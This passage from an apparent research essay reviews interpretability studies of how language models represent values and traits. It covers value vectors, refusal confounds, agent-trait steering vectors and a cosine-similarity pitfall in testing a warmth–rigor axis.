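*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* comes closest. It uses the 43,960 requests that set two values against each other, and 265 broad values from Huang and colleagues' list. For each value, the researchers calculated a vector from a model's activations on the example answers in the scoring guide. In both models they plotted, PCA on the vectors gave two main directions, which they called "safe vs. non-safe" and "emotions vs. logic". These seem very similar to two of the Claude axes, deference against caution and warmth against rigor. According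 to The Decoder, those are the two axes whose poles trade off.

The match is suggestive, but it has two problems. Claude 4 Opus wrote the example answers, so the vectors describe how other models represent Claude's text, not how their own replies vary. And for some values, such as intellectual property rights, the answers that most favour the value are refusals, so the "safe" direction may largely measure refusing. When the researchers wrote a new set of requests and answers without refusals, the two directions explained less of the variance.

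In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied a stage of training in which the open model Olmo 3 learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They used only the activations for those pairs to predict how the model's values would change, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. But most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. A change in one habit can therefore look like a change in many values, so a shift along a labelled axis may come from a habit rather than the trait in the label.

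A pattern in a model's answers may not have a matching pattern inside the model. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 models each of 272 students' answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them predict that student's answers to six others. They checked whether traits that correlate in people also correlated in the predictions, and whether the directions they computed for 16 traits inside each model were similar when the traits were correlated. In the largest Qwen model with instruction training, the similarities matched the human correlations at 0.66. In the version without that training, the match was 0.13, although its predictions also reproduced the correlations and even exaggerated them. This second model may represent the traits in a form that the method can't detect, so the result doesn't prove that the structure is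 missing.

Yap built vectors for five traits of AI agents (autonomy, persistence, deference, risk and tool use) and found that all five mainly changed whether the agent acted alone or turned to the user. The vectors for risk and tool use had almost no similarity (−0.02), so different internal directions can affect the same dimension of behaviour. However, this single dimension comes partly from the scoring. A run counted as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, which made those two traits opposites by definition.

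A direct test of the warmth–rigor axis would need to avoid a similar trap. It seems natural to compute one direction for warmth and another for rigor and compare them. Their cosine similarity would be −1 if they were exact opposites and 0 if they were unrelated. But suppose the model represents the two qualities separately, with equally strong and unrelated directions, and each label applies to half the replies. If the labels have a correlation of r, the warm replies differ from the others partly in rigor, and the similarity comes out as

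2r / (1 + r²)

The correlation of −0.33 from the bakery table gives a similarity of −0.60, so two separate qualities would look like opposites because few of the replies had both. Researchers can prevent this by using equal numbers of replies labelled with both qualities, only warmth, only rigor, and neither. The similarity would then be 0 if the qualities were separate, and a clearly negative value would be evidence of a real opposition inside the model. Researchers could then steer along each direction and ask people to judge whether more warmth came with less rigor, without telling them which replies were steered.
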